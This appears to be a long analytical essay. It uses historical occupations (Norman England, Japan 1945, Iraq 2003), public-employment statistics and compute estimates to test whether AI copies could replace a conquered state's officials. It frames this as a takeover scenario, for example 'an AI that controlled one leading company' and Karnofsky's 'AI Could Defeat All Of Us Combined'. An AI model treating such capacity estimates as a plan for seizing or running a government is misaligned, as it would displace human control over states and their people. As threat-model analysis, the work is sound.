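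William replaced native lords on a scale that shows scarcity didn't compel him to keep them. There were at most a few thousand important positions, and he had enough followers to fill them. He could also pay these men with estates instead of salaries. The cost of new men held back the colonial governments in Africa, but William's followers had invaded partly in the hope of getting an estate, so the need to reward them gave him a reason to replace native lords.

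Local knowledge was harder to replace than the lords, but a conqueror can need native people as informants without needing to keep them in office. Domesday Book records who held each estate in King Edward's time, which a Norman who arrived in 1067 could only have learned from people who were already there. Once the commissioners had written the answers down, the king no longer needed those witnesses for that information.

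The early risings against William failed, and the new landed class was still in place when he died in 1087. An eleventh-century duke had the resources to replace a conquered elite, but doing so took years of war and devastation, and the replacement stopped well above village level.

### Japan after 1945: a strong occupier that kept the government

The United States chose to govern Japan through the Japanese state even though it had more than enough people to try governing directly. It had some twelve million people in uniform worldwide at the end of the war, and by the end of 1945 it had about 430,000 troops in Japan, or about one for every 170 Japanese.

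President Truman approved the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *U.S. Initial Post-Surrender Policy for Japan* (1945) on 6 September. It directed the Supreme Commander, General Douglas MacArthur, to work through the Japanese government, including the Emperor, as long as that produced satisfactory results. The reasons it gave were "the present character of Japanese society" and the wish to achieve American aims with a "minimum commitment" of forces and resources.

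The policy doesn't define the character of Japanese society, but the phrase most likely refers to the habit of obedience to the Emperor and his officials. The other reason, to commit few forces, reflects a wish to save resources and doesn't necessarily mean that the occupier couldn't find more. Under the same policy, the Japanese authorities were responsible for the economy, and the Allies would not take on the burden of repairing the war damage.

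Earlier plans can show which parts of the policy depended on circumstances. *Japan*, a 1944 memorandum by the State Department's Inter-Divisional Area Committee on the Far East, proposed a much more direct form of military government that would abolish the cabinet and the Diet (the parliament) as policy-making bodies and put American civil affairs officers in the posts of ministers and vice-ministers. But the planners expected to keep much of the machinery that ran the police, schools, railways and post, to avoid "an impossible burden of administrative detail". So even this plan would have replaced Japanese officials only in supervisory posts. The planners also hoped to move quickly from supervising local government to inspecting it.

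The basic policy paper of June 1945 still provided for direct military administration, according to *U.S. Initial Post-Surrender Policy for Japan*, a commentary by Japan's National Diet Library. The drafters added indirect control to the policy on 11 August, after the Allies had issued their terms of surrender, and spelled it out on 22 August. By then Japan was surrendering with a working government and an emperor who could order his officials to cooperate, whereas the United States had not suddenly become short of administrators.

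The occupiers of Japan left the Japanese to run the ministries and used their own manpower to inspect them. The U.S. Army's *Gun Seibu*, an article on military government in Japan, explains that staff at Eighth Army headquarters had the job of making sure the Japanese carried out directives. The policy was to use the existing form of government, "not to support it", and the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur* (1945) allowed MacArthur to act directly whenever he needed to. The occupation eventually barred about 200,000 people from public life, but most were former military officers and only a small fraction were civilian bureaucrats.

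The arrangement worked by its own standards. MacArthur's public information officer, Frayne Baker, wrote that the occupation had quickly disarmed Japan (Baker (2015), in *Occupation of Japan*, an army reposting of an article he wrote at MacArthur's direction). In August 1949 MacArthur told his forces that extensive surveillance was no longer necessary and that the Japanese government would take on more responsibility, according to *Occupation of Japan*, a newspaper report from Tokyo. Both accounts come from the occupier, but there is little doubt that the Japanese state kept functioning, that the occupation met no serious armed resistance, and that it ended in 1952.

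### Iraq in 2003: removing officials without replacements

In Iraq, by contrast, the occupiers removed senior native officials before they had replacements. The Coalition Provisional Authority issued its Order No. 1, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society*, on 16 May 2003, about five weeks after American troops took Baghdad. The order dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's ruling Ba'ath Party from public posts and barred them from future public employment. It also required screening of everyone in the top three layers of management in ministries, universities, hospitals and other public institutions. Anyone found to be a full party member would lose their job.

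The order's stated reasons were that Ba'athist networks threatened Coalition forces and representative government, and that those in authority should be acceptable to the people of Iraq. These concerns had some basis. John Sawers, the British envoy in Baghdad, reported that ordinary people there feared the Ba'athists' return, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war. He also criticised the first American administrators for choosing senior party figures as partners in the trade and health ministries. In a poll published that August, over 94 per cent of Iraqis wanted at least some Ba'athists removed from office. Because the familiar authorities were a liability here, the need to secure obedience was a reason to dismiss them.

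Nobody was sure how many people the order covered. Paul Bremer, the head of the Authority, put the number at about 20,000, Sawers at about 30,000, and the British Cabinet Office at 33,000. Bremer called his figure 1 per cent of the party's members, but the Iraq Inquiry's *De-Ba'athification* gives a British intelligence estimate of 600,000 to 700,000 members, of which 20,000 would be about 3 per cent. The British had wanted the order to cover only the top three ranks, about 5,000 people. Including the fourth rank added many more of the technical managers the Coalition expected to need, because senior careers under Saddam had required party membership.

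The lack of replacements showed almost at once. Thirteen days after signing the order, Bremer told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that he needed more qualified staff because of it. He later said he had exempted nearly all the directors general for administration because the government could not run its payroll without them. An American general in Kirkuk let teachers and doctors keep their jobs on his own authority. An official American history of the reconstruction concluded that the order had left Iraq with fewer capable bureaucrats and limited what the ministries could do.

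The Iraq Inquiry judged that the early decisions on de-Ba'athification had a "significant and lasting negative impact" on Iraq. The International Center for Transitional Justice, which works on how countries deal with past abuses, goes further in *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (2013), blaming the purge for the collapse of many state functions.

That second judgement may put too much weight on one decision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a second order in May 2003 dissolved Iraq's military and intelligence services, which had 500,000 members. Looters had also stripped many ministries. According to a RAND study that the Iraq Inquiry cites, only about 10,000 people left office under de-Ba'athification in the first three months, fewer than the number of senior jobs that normally change hands with a new American president. The Authority's director of operations told the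 Inquiry that he thought critics overstated the harm, though he admitted he had no evidence.

The comparison with a new president is less reassuring than it sounds, because a new administration arrives with candidates for the vacant jobs, while the Authority had few people who knew how an Iraqi ministry worked. Bremer said that the Coalition did not know Iraq as well as the Iraqis did, which was why he set up an Iraqi council to help decide whom to remove. Iraq is therefore good evidence that removing officials does harm when the conqueror has nobody to replace them. It is weaker evidence about whether the shortage that mattered was of people or of knowledge, since the Authority lacked both.

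The dismissals also created opponents. Within days of the order, Bremer discussed with Blair's foreign policy adviser the need for more patrols and the "new reservoir of angry men" that the order and the dissolution of the security ministries would produce. Two British ambassadors later said that Sunni Arabs felt excluded and believed the policy hit their community hardest. In April 2004 the Americans began letting some senior ex-Ba'athists back into the security forces.

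### Which reasons more staff would remove

Scarcity was a reason for keeping native officials, and in much of colonial Africa probably the main one, but not the only one. So the first premise of the argument about AI copies is partly true. How much this matters depends on how extra staff would affect each of the four reasons.

More staff would remove the shortage if the newcomers could do the work. The Normans had enough followers to take over the land, and they did. Iraq's ministries would have coped better with the purge if the Coalition had brought thousands of competent administrators. None of the conquerors here tried wholesale replacement of the people in operating posts, who were far more numerous.

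Hiring more ordinary staff does not solve a shortage of money, because they have to be paid. Sending another thousand British officers to Nigeria in 1932 would have made its budget problem worse. Only staff cheaper than the native clerks, who were already inexpensive, would have helped. An AI instance might be cheaper, depending on how much computing it needs to do a clerk's job reliably.

Extra staff would help with local knowledge more slowly. Some of what native officials know is in the files, which enough staff who read the language could work through. The rest is in people's heads, so a conqueror has to ask for it. With more staff, he can question more people and compare their answers, as the Domesday commissioners did on a large scale. But he still depends on local people to tell him the truth, and he depends on them longest for things that keep changing, such as who is feuding with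 whom.

Conquerors kept native officials partly because people obeyed them, and having more administrators would do least to remove that reason. Another thousand Americans in Tokyo would not have had the Emperor's authority, and more British officers in Delhi would not have satisfied Indians who wanted a share in governing themselves. A conqueror can partly replace consent with force. Lange found that colonies with more police per head sent far fewer cases to customary courts (a correlation of −0.82), which suggests that coercion and cooperation were partly substitutes. But force takes police on the streets, which extra office staff would not provide. Replacing officials can also create new resistance, however good the replacements are, because the people who lose their posts are still in the country.

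## Counting the posts in a modern state

Colonial staff lists are a poor guide to how many officials a ruler would need today, because colonial governments did much less than modern ones. In most of Africa they collected taxes, kept order, built some roads and railways, and left much of the schooling to missionaries. A modern state runs schools and hospitals, pays pensions and benefits, taxes incomes and sales, and often supplies water and electricity.

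In 2023, government employed 18.4 per cent of all workers in the average member country of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, according to its *Employment in general government*. The share was 30.1 per cent in Norway and under 10 per cent in Chile, Japan and Korea. In some countries, private or non-profit organisations employ nurses and teachers with public money, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them. A conqueror who left those organisations alone would have fewer posts to fill.

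The world figure is lower, at 11 per cent of employment, according to statisticians at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, cited in the Nigerian Tribune's *UN Public Service Day*. They put the public sector's share at 16 per cent in high-income countries, 7 per cent in low-income countries and 25 per cent in the Arab States.

The gap between rich and poor countries is wider per head of population. The World Bank's *Do policymakers underappreciate public employment?*, which counts employees of state-owned companies, gives an average of 87 public employees per 1,000 people in high-income countries and 23 in low-income ones. The World Bank's *Public Workforce Performance and Prosperity* gives a range of 50 to 140 for high-income countries and reports that low-income ones often have only 10 to 20. It describes the poorer governments as understaffed, with acute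 shortages in health, education, public safety and tax administration. A conqueror of a poor country would therefore have fewer posts to fill, but would also take over a state that was already failing to do much of its work.

### A reference country of 50 million people

Suppose a country of 50 million people has the OECD's average share of public employment. That share is a percentage of people in work, so we first need the number of workers. The ONS's *Public sector employment, UK* (2026), from the UK's Office for National Statistics, counts 6.21 million public employees in June 2026 and puts them at 18.0 per cent of everyone in work. This implies about 34.5 million workers in a population of nearly 70 million, or about half. Assuming a slightly lower 48 per cent for the reference country gives:

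- 50 million people × 48 per cent = 24 million workers
- 24 million workers × 18.4 per cent = 4.4 million public employees

If 45 per cent of people were in work, there would be 4.1 million posts, and if 50 per cent were, there would be 4.6 million. A separate calculation from the World Bank's average of 87 per 1,000 gives 4.35 million, so the figure seems reasonably solid for a rich country. The total would be 7.2 million at Norway's share and 1.15 million at the low-income average of 23 per 1,000.

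These are counts of people, many of whom work part-time. In March 2026 the UK Civil Service had 558,000 people doing the work of 524,000 full-time staff (Markson 2026, *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000*). At the same ratio, 4.4 million people would fill 4.1 million full-time posts. Part-time work is probably more common in hospitals and schools than in the Civil Service, so 4 million is a fair round number.

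### What the posts are

The ONS bulletin sorts public employees mainly by employer. The last column of the table applies the UK shares to the 4 million posts, assuming part-time work is equally common everywhere.

| Part of the UK public sector, June 2026 | People | Share | Posts in the reference country |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Service | 2.07 million | 33% | 1.33 million |
| Local government, including council schools, social care and police | 1.97 million | 32% | 1.27 million |
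| Other central government, including academy schools and the armed forces | 1.45 million | 23% | 0.94 million |
| Civil Service | 557,000 | 9% | 0.36 million |
| Public corporations | 160,000 | 3% | 0.10 million |

The Civil Service accounts for only about one in eleven posts, including those of some prison officers and border guards. Schools appear in two rows because councils run some of them and central government directly funds the others, called academies. Most British water and electricity companies are private, so a country with state-owned utilities would have more posts than the table shows.

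The World Bank sorts jobs by function instead. It counts half of all public sector jobs as education, health, social security and public safety, and another 20 per cent as public administration.

### Which posts need a body on the spot

A hospital employs both surgeons and payroll clerks, so neither breakdown separates desk work from work done in person. Work diaries come closer to separating them. In February 2024 the ONS ran a pilot survey in which public sector workers in Great Britain recorded their activities over a day. They spent 40 per cent of their working time on activities specific to their service, such as managing patients, teaching or policing, and 60 per cent on activities common to all services, such as keeping records, analysing data and holding meetings.

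Frontline workers, who tend to deal directly with the public, spent 66 per cent of their time on the service-specific activities, and other staff spent 13 per cent. The overall figure was 40 per cent, so frontline workers must have worked about half of all the hours.

Frontline work overlaps with work that must be done on site, but the two are not the same. A benefits adviser who answers the telephone is on the front line but could do the whole job from a desk, while a hospital cleaner has to be in the hospital but may never deal with the public. The ONS also warns that these results come from a pilot and that it had to use judgement in classifying staff such as receptionists.

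Some desk work is also hard to separate from the physical work around it. Record keeping took more than 15 per cent of working time in prisons, probation and the courts, but a prison officer's record often describes something the officer saw, so an AI instance could write it up only after somebody told it what had happened. One teacher told the ONS that writing reports on individual pupils informed their teaching. If AI took over the paperwork of ten teachers, it would save many hours, but the school might still need all ten.

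Supervisory posts are comparatively few. In the UK, the senior civil service makes up a little over 1 per cent of the Civil Service. If the same proportion held across the whole public sector, the reference country would have about 50,000 supervisory posts. Nearly all of the work in these posts is reading, deciding and giving instructions, although inspectors sometimes have to visit in person.

### Rating the tasks

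Researchers usually estimate how much of this work a machine could do by breaking it into tasks and rating each one. An older test, which labour economists developed for ordinary computers, is whether a task is routine, meaning repetitive and governed by rules. A newer test is whether a language model could cut the time a task takes.

The most detailed application of the older test to government is *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers listed 377 services that UK central government offers to the public and estimated that these handle 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of those are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, which computers already do. The researchers concentrated on 201 services in which an official has to decide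 something, such as whether to issue a passport or grant a benefit. These handle about 143 million transactions a year.

For each of the 201 services, a researcher went through the web page and application process, worked out what the government would have to do, and matched those steps to task descriptions from an international classification of occupations. The average service had about seven tasks. The study classed each task as routine or non-routine, and called a service "highly automatable" if at least 75 per cent of its tasks were routine. Of the 201 services, 149 met this threshold, and they handled 84 per cent of the 143 million transactions.

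That 84 per cent covers a very small part of the state. Straub and colleagues calculate that saving one minute on each of these transactions would save the work of about 1,200 full-time staff, and UK central government has around 500,000 civil servants. Even if each transaction took an hour, together they would occupy only about 71,000 people, or just over 1 per cent of British public employees. The study leaves out local government, the health service and the police. It also counts only new applications, so it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for one disability benefit but none of the work on the 1.4 million existing claims.

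The scoring is fairly crude. The researchers had no data on how long each task took, so they weighted all tasks equally. A service with six quick filing tasks and two long interviews would pass the test even if the interviews took up most of the working day. The researchers worked from public web pages without the departments' help, and they couldn't measure how much of the work computers already do. They acknowledge these limits and add that economists often disagree about which tasks are routine. They also reject the idea that AI could directly replace the staff involved.

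In other ways the test is too strict. Language models can do much work that isn't routine, such as drafting a reply to an unusual complaint. When Straub and colleagues re-examined 20 of the less routine services, they rated 14 as having medium potential for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and one as having high potential. Appeals against immigration decisions scored among the lowest, and the researchers expected them to keep a considerable human component. That is surely partly because people think a person should decide an appeal, which a conqueror might not care about.

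A later project at the same institute, published as *Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025), largely solves the problem of equal weights by using the ONS diaries. The researchers scored each activity by how far generative AI could reduce the time people spend on it, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025). Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, reports that they scored 91 activities between 0 and 1 and concluded that AI could support about 41 per cent of public sector working time. The figure was 47 per cent for staff away from the front line and 38 per cent for frontline staff.

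AI "supports" a task if it makes the person doing it faster, and according to the report, AI will probably assist staff more often than it replaces them, so the 41 per cent is not a share of posts that AI could fill. Education had the highest score of any sector, at 49 per cent. But in the ONS diaries, on days when education workers dealt with students at all, they spent about 81 per cent of their time doing so. Much of the 49 per cent therefore seems to come from work with students, where AI might help to plan a lesson but somebody still has to keep order in the classroom. Better models would raise the scores, which reflect the AI of the time, but would not remove the need for that person.

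*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, found that public employees used AI heavily for reading, writing and editing documents. In every profession, they used it least for work directly with the public. These findings show where AI is convenient today, but they don't prove where it could replace someone. The UK Statistics Authority says there is still no agreed view of how feasible the hoped-for productivity gains are, or what they would cost.

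### Three counts of desk posts

None of these studies counts desk posts, so any count has to combine their findings with some judgement. The three counts below all start from the reference country's 4 million full-time posts.

| Count | What it includes | Arithmetic | Desk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Public administration only | 20% of 4 million | 0.8 million |
| Middle | Staff away from the front line, less a quarter for cleaners, cooks, drivers and similar jobs | 50% of 4 million, less a quarter | 1.5 million |
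| High | All time spent on activities common to every service, including the paperwork of teachers and nurses | 60% of 4 million | 2.4 million |

The low count leaves out payroll clerks in hospitals and secretaries in schools, so it is probably too low for an AI that could do desk work well. The high count measures hours rather than whole posts. It is the right figure for how much work AI instances might take on, but it doesn't mean a ruler could dismiss 2.4 million people, because many of those hours are worked by people whose other duties must be done in person. The high count also includes some meetings and other activities that may need people to be present.

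The middle count is the best estimate, though the deduction of a quarter is a guess. Werner's figures suggest that the count may be too high. In those figures, AI could support 38 per cent of frontline workers' time, 47 per cent of other staff's time and 41 per cent overall, which implies that frontline workers account for about two-thirds of the hours rather than half. That would reduce the middle count to about 1 million. The two calculations draw on the same survey, so the difference probably comes from rounding or from how the researchers weighted the diaries.

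On the middle count, about 2.5 million of the 4 million posts need a person or a robot on the spot.

### A ruler who wants less

A conqueror might want only taxes and order, in which case he could close the schools and clinics, or leave them to whoever would pay for them. The UK's tax authority has roughly 65,000 staff, equivalent to nearly 50,000 in a country of 50 million. Adding the desk work of the police, courts and prisons, and the registers of land and population, might bring the total to between 100,000 and 200,000. That range is a rough guess, but it is far below the middle count of 1.5 million.

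The conqueror would need police on the streets in addition to these desk posts. England and Wales have nearly 150,000 police officers, equivalent to about 120,000 in the reference country, for a population that mostly accepts the government. A conqueror who had just stopped paying pensions would probably need more.

The conqueror could instead keep the native officials and only supervise them. At the colonial African ratio of one administrator to about 28,000 people, he would need about 1,800 supervisors. Filling all the supervisory posts of a modern state would take about 50,000. With AI he might assign one inspector to every 20 officials, which no colonial government could have afforded. That would take 200,000 inspectors, still less than a seventh of the middle count.

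## Estimating how many AI instances the chips could run

In a rich country of 50 million people, roughly 1.5 million public-sector jobs consist mainly of desk work. Whether AI could fill them depends partly on how many instances the available chips could run, and published estimates range from about 100,000 to several billion. Some of that range reflects uncertainty, mainly about how big the leading models are and how much text they must produce to do an hour's work. But much of it arises because the estimates count different things and cover different sets of chips.

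One source of confusion is the unit, which can be concurrent agents or digital workers. Concurrent agents are AI instances running at the same moment on a given stock of chips. A digital worker is the amount of AI output that someone judges equal to one person's working day, on tasks the AI can do. The number of digital workers per agent isn't fixed, because an agent can run all night and may write much faster than a person thinks, but it may also need many more words to reach the same answer.

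An agent writing 50 tokens a second without a break would produce 4.3 million tokens a day. That equals 18 digital workers if a person's working day amounts to 240,000 tokens, but only about half of one if it amounts to 8 million. Both figures for the working day come from the same article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

### Counting tokens

The article, from October 2025, estimates how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy with the chips it had. Epoch AI worked out from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100s. About 44 per cent of this capacity, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments.

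An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so 480,000 of them could do at most about 8 × 10²⁵ a day (an 8 followed by 25 zeros). In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI assumed that they reached only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak. That leaves about 10²⁵ operations a day.

We can convert operations into tokens because a model does roughly two operations per token for each of its active parameters, meaning the numbers in its file that it uses for that token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. This gives 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

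A separate calculation based on usage gave a result in the same range. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at its rate of growth it would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus another quarter for customers who use the models through their own software, total usage would be 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two calculations and got a median of 19 trillion.

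The agreement supports the order of magnitude but not much more. The 4,000 tokens per message is an assumption, and halving it would halve the result. Epoch AI also points to Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or over 30 trillion a day, but that count probably includes text that the models only read. The usage figure also measures work that OpenAI was already doing for its customers. The company would have to stop serving them if it used these chips to govern a country.

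The last step is to estimate how many tokens' worth of thinking a person does in a workday. Epoch AI used an estimate of how fast people think, about 380 words a minute, because counting only words spoken or written would miss most of what people do at work. Over eight hours, that is roughly 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

This estimate treats a GPT-5 token as equal in value to a token of human thought, which may well be wrong. So Epoch AI also tried a rate based on tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million digital workers.

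The METR rate seems the better guide because it reflects how much a real model had to write to finish a real task. But the tasks are all about software, and other kinds of work may take fewer tokens. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, which GPT-5 can do with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would imply.

Blending the two rates gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR range, so the thinking-speed rate seems to affect mostly the upper end. The interval is too wide for the 7 million figure to be reliable, but it makes a true number in the thousands hard to believe.

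### Dividing by the brain

Another approach divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, assuming that an AI would need as much computation as a person to do the same job. Epoch AI ran this calculation on the same OpenAI chips for comparison. At 10²⁵ operations a day, the chips do about 1.16 × 10²⁰ a second. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is enough for 116,000 brains, which the article rounds to 100,000.

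Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, which can't be right, because seven million is 70 times 100,000. A ratio of 500 would need a main estimate of at least 50 million.

A ratio of 70 still overstates the disagreement, because the two figures assume different working hours. The 7 million digital workers each work eight hours a day, whereas the 116,000 brains run around the clock and would do as much as about 350,000 people on eight-hour days. The ratio for equal working hours is therefore about 20.

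The remaining gap comes from how little computation a language model needs to produce text. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 8 tokens a second. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, each token of thought takes more than 10¹⁴ operations. GPT-5 uses between 1/200 and 1/1,200 as many operations per token. Using the METR rate reduces this advantage, because on those tasks GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person's thinking speed would suggest.

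The token method is better for judging what a given model can do now, because it uses the compute that model actually needs. The brain method is more useful as a caution about future models. A model that could do everything an official does might have to be much larger than GPT-5, or generate many more reasoning tokens, which would lower the number of instances towards the brain figure. It could also need less compute than a brain, as GPT-5 already does on the tasks it can manage.

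The brain figure is uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it is hard to estimate how much computation a brain does. If a brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same chips would match the computation of more than a million brains.

Forethought's estimate of 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 also relies on the brain comparison. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a billion copies would need 500 million H100-equivalents running constantly at peak speed.

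### From one company to the world

The estimates of 7 million digital workers and 100,000 brains cover only OpenAI's inference chips. The world had over 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the 480,000 in the OpenAI estimate were about 3 per cent of the total.

Scaling up in proportion gives about 220 million digital workers for the whole world, or 3.6 million brains running continuously. To reach that total, every company would have to stop training models and use all its chips to run something like GPT-5, as efficiently as OpenAI did. If companies instead divided their chips between running models and other uses as OpenAI did, the total would be a little under 100 million.

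An AI that controlled one leading company would start with enough chips to run millions of instances. It could run hundreds of millions only if it controlled nearly every data center on earth. People who claim that AI copies could staff any government often switch from the smaller number to the larger without saying so.

01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) gives a rougher estimate of 6.8 million digital employees for the world's computing power. Its closeness to the 7 million for OpenAI is a coincidence, since the post counts AI employees before allowing for their speed. The post then argues that they could match the code and document output of 68 to 680 million people, because they write 10 to 100 times faster. The scaled-up figure of 220 million falls inside that range.

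The speed advantage doesn't apply to all desk work. An agent operating ordinary desktop software, with menus to open and screens to load, needs 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person, and 01.me concludes that it would not be much faster. Much of a government's record keeping presumably happens in such software.

### Counting memory

Memory often limits the number of instances when agents work on long tasks, but both methods so far assume that the limit is arithmetic.

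A model generates each new token using all the text it has already read and written. Recomputing the intermediate results for that text each time would be very slow, so the system stores them in a KV cache in fast memory. Instances running on the same group of chips can share one copy of the model, but each needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text.

A rack of chips with 20,000 gigabytes of total memory could run 300 agents if the model takes up 5,000 gigabytes and each agent's cache takes up 50. Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would not make room for more agents, but halving the amount of text held in each agent's cache would raise the number to 600. These numbers are invented, but real systems behave in much the same way. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on running AI agents, describes chips whose arithmetic units and memory connections are both underused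 because the memory is full.

AI agents reread a lot of text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* covers figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. By August 2026, agents on OpenRouter were using 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion, but more than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. Rereading cached text takes little arithmetic, but the text occupies memory the whole time, so a token count can be a poor guide to how many agents a set of chips could hold.

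Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise an Epoch AI estimate from October 2026 that starts from memory. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, so the estimate counts concurrent agents. It has three steps:

1. Project how much high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
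2. Work out how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, that much memory could equip.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time.

The estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory because it is one of the parts that limit AI chip production. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the memory supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A forecast of memory shipments is therefore a fairly good guide to chip production.

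The third step is harder because the number of agents per chip depends on how fast each one has to run. The same chip can serve a few agents quickly or many slowly. Tests called serving benchmarks therefore set a minimum speed. One of them, described in Artificial Analysis' *All articles*, replays real sessions of coding agents and finds the most agents a system can run at once while each still meets its targets for response time and writing speed.

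Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a result of 33 to 171 million concurrent agents for frontier models (the most capable ones). Part of the range must come from the secrecy around these models. An outsider can benchmark an open model on a known chip, but has to work backward from things like price for a closed one. The estimate draws on both benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour.

Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion concurrent agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open Chinese model. That is 11 to 58 times the frontier figure, a bigger difference than any plausible error in the chip count would make. The choice of model matters more than the supply of memory, and if a more efficient model were good enough for routine files, a ruler could run many more instances.

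The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to another estimate listed by Epoch AI. If prices are falling because the models use less hardware, rather than because profits are shrinking, an instance as capable as today's best would soon need far less chip capacity.

Li and Bye compare agents with people by hours worked. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees. By this measure, the frontier range becomes about 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and the DeepSeek figure becomes 8 billion. These figures don't account for how much an agent gets done in an hour, so they are not the same as counts of digital workers.

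The number of agents would probably be lower in practice. The calculation assumes that all the memory is used to run agents, and Li and Bye note that delays in building data centers could hold up the hardware. In a separate calculation of revenue, they assume that only 20 per cent of the computing power runs models for paying customers. Applying that share to the estimate of 33 to 171 million agents gives about 7 to 34 million.

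Real chips may also fall short of what performance models predict. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how many agents a chip can serve, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). A test on the open model Kimi K3 found that a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The October estimate used serving benchmarks, so it may not share this error, but it could plausibly be too high or too low by a factor of two.

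### Why memory gives fewer instances per chip

The token and memory estimates are further apart than they look. The figure of 220 million digital workers falls within the range of 140 to 700 million full-time workers, but the first figure is for the chips that existed in January 2026, and the second includes two more years of production. Converting both to concurrent agents shows the size of the gap.

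OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would keep about 4.4 million instances writing continuously at 50 tokens a second. Scaling that up to all the world's chips in January 2026 gives roughly 140 million instances. The stock of computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), and at that rate the chips could run about 1.5 billion instances by the end of 2027. The memory method gives 33 to 171 million, or 9 to 45 times fewer.

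Most of the difference probably comes from the length of the text. The token estimate assumes an average message of 4,000 tokens. In the workload behind Epoch AI's index, each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 at a time, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. That is about 65 times as much text to store. Modern models compress their caches, so memory use may rise somewhat less than that, but the extra text is easily enough to account for the gap. The leading models of late 2026 may also be bigger than GPT-5 was.

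The right method depends on the job. The token method works well enough for an instance that answers short letters one at a time, starting afresh with each, because this resembles a ChatGPT conversation. The lower, memory-based estimate is safer when an instance has to keep the details of a tax dispute or a hospital's accounts in memory for days, which is closer to what a coding agent does.

Newer chips narrow the gap. By the index, one GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, a slightly improved H100, although its lead in raw arithmetic is much smaller. Because newer chips have improved more at serving agents than at arithmetic, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times (Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). So a conversion from H100-equivalents to agents that was right in 2025 would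 be too low a year later.

### Two earlier forecasts

One of the best-known estimates comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He argued that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He reasoned that training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy, so the hardware used for training can run a great many.

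Karnofsky's figure, which is for a single developer, is higher than the 33 to 171 million frontier agents that, on current estimates, all the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run. It is well below the 1.9 billion agents possible with an efficient model.

The comparison is not quite fair to him, because his figure is for a future system with a far larger training run. A run of 10³⁰ operations, for example, uses enough computation to run 300 million copies for a year at 10¹⁴ operations a second each. OpenAI's 2025 inference chips would have needed about 270 years to perform that many operations. His number may still turn out to be right for the system he had in mind, but it is at least ten times too high as a count of what a company could run today.

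The other forecast comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of the company's computing power, mostly on chips designed for running models. Dean based the calculation on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, rather than how fast it can do arithmetic.

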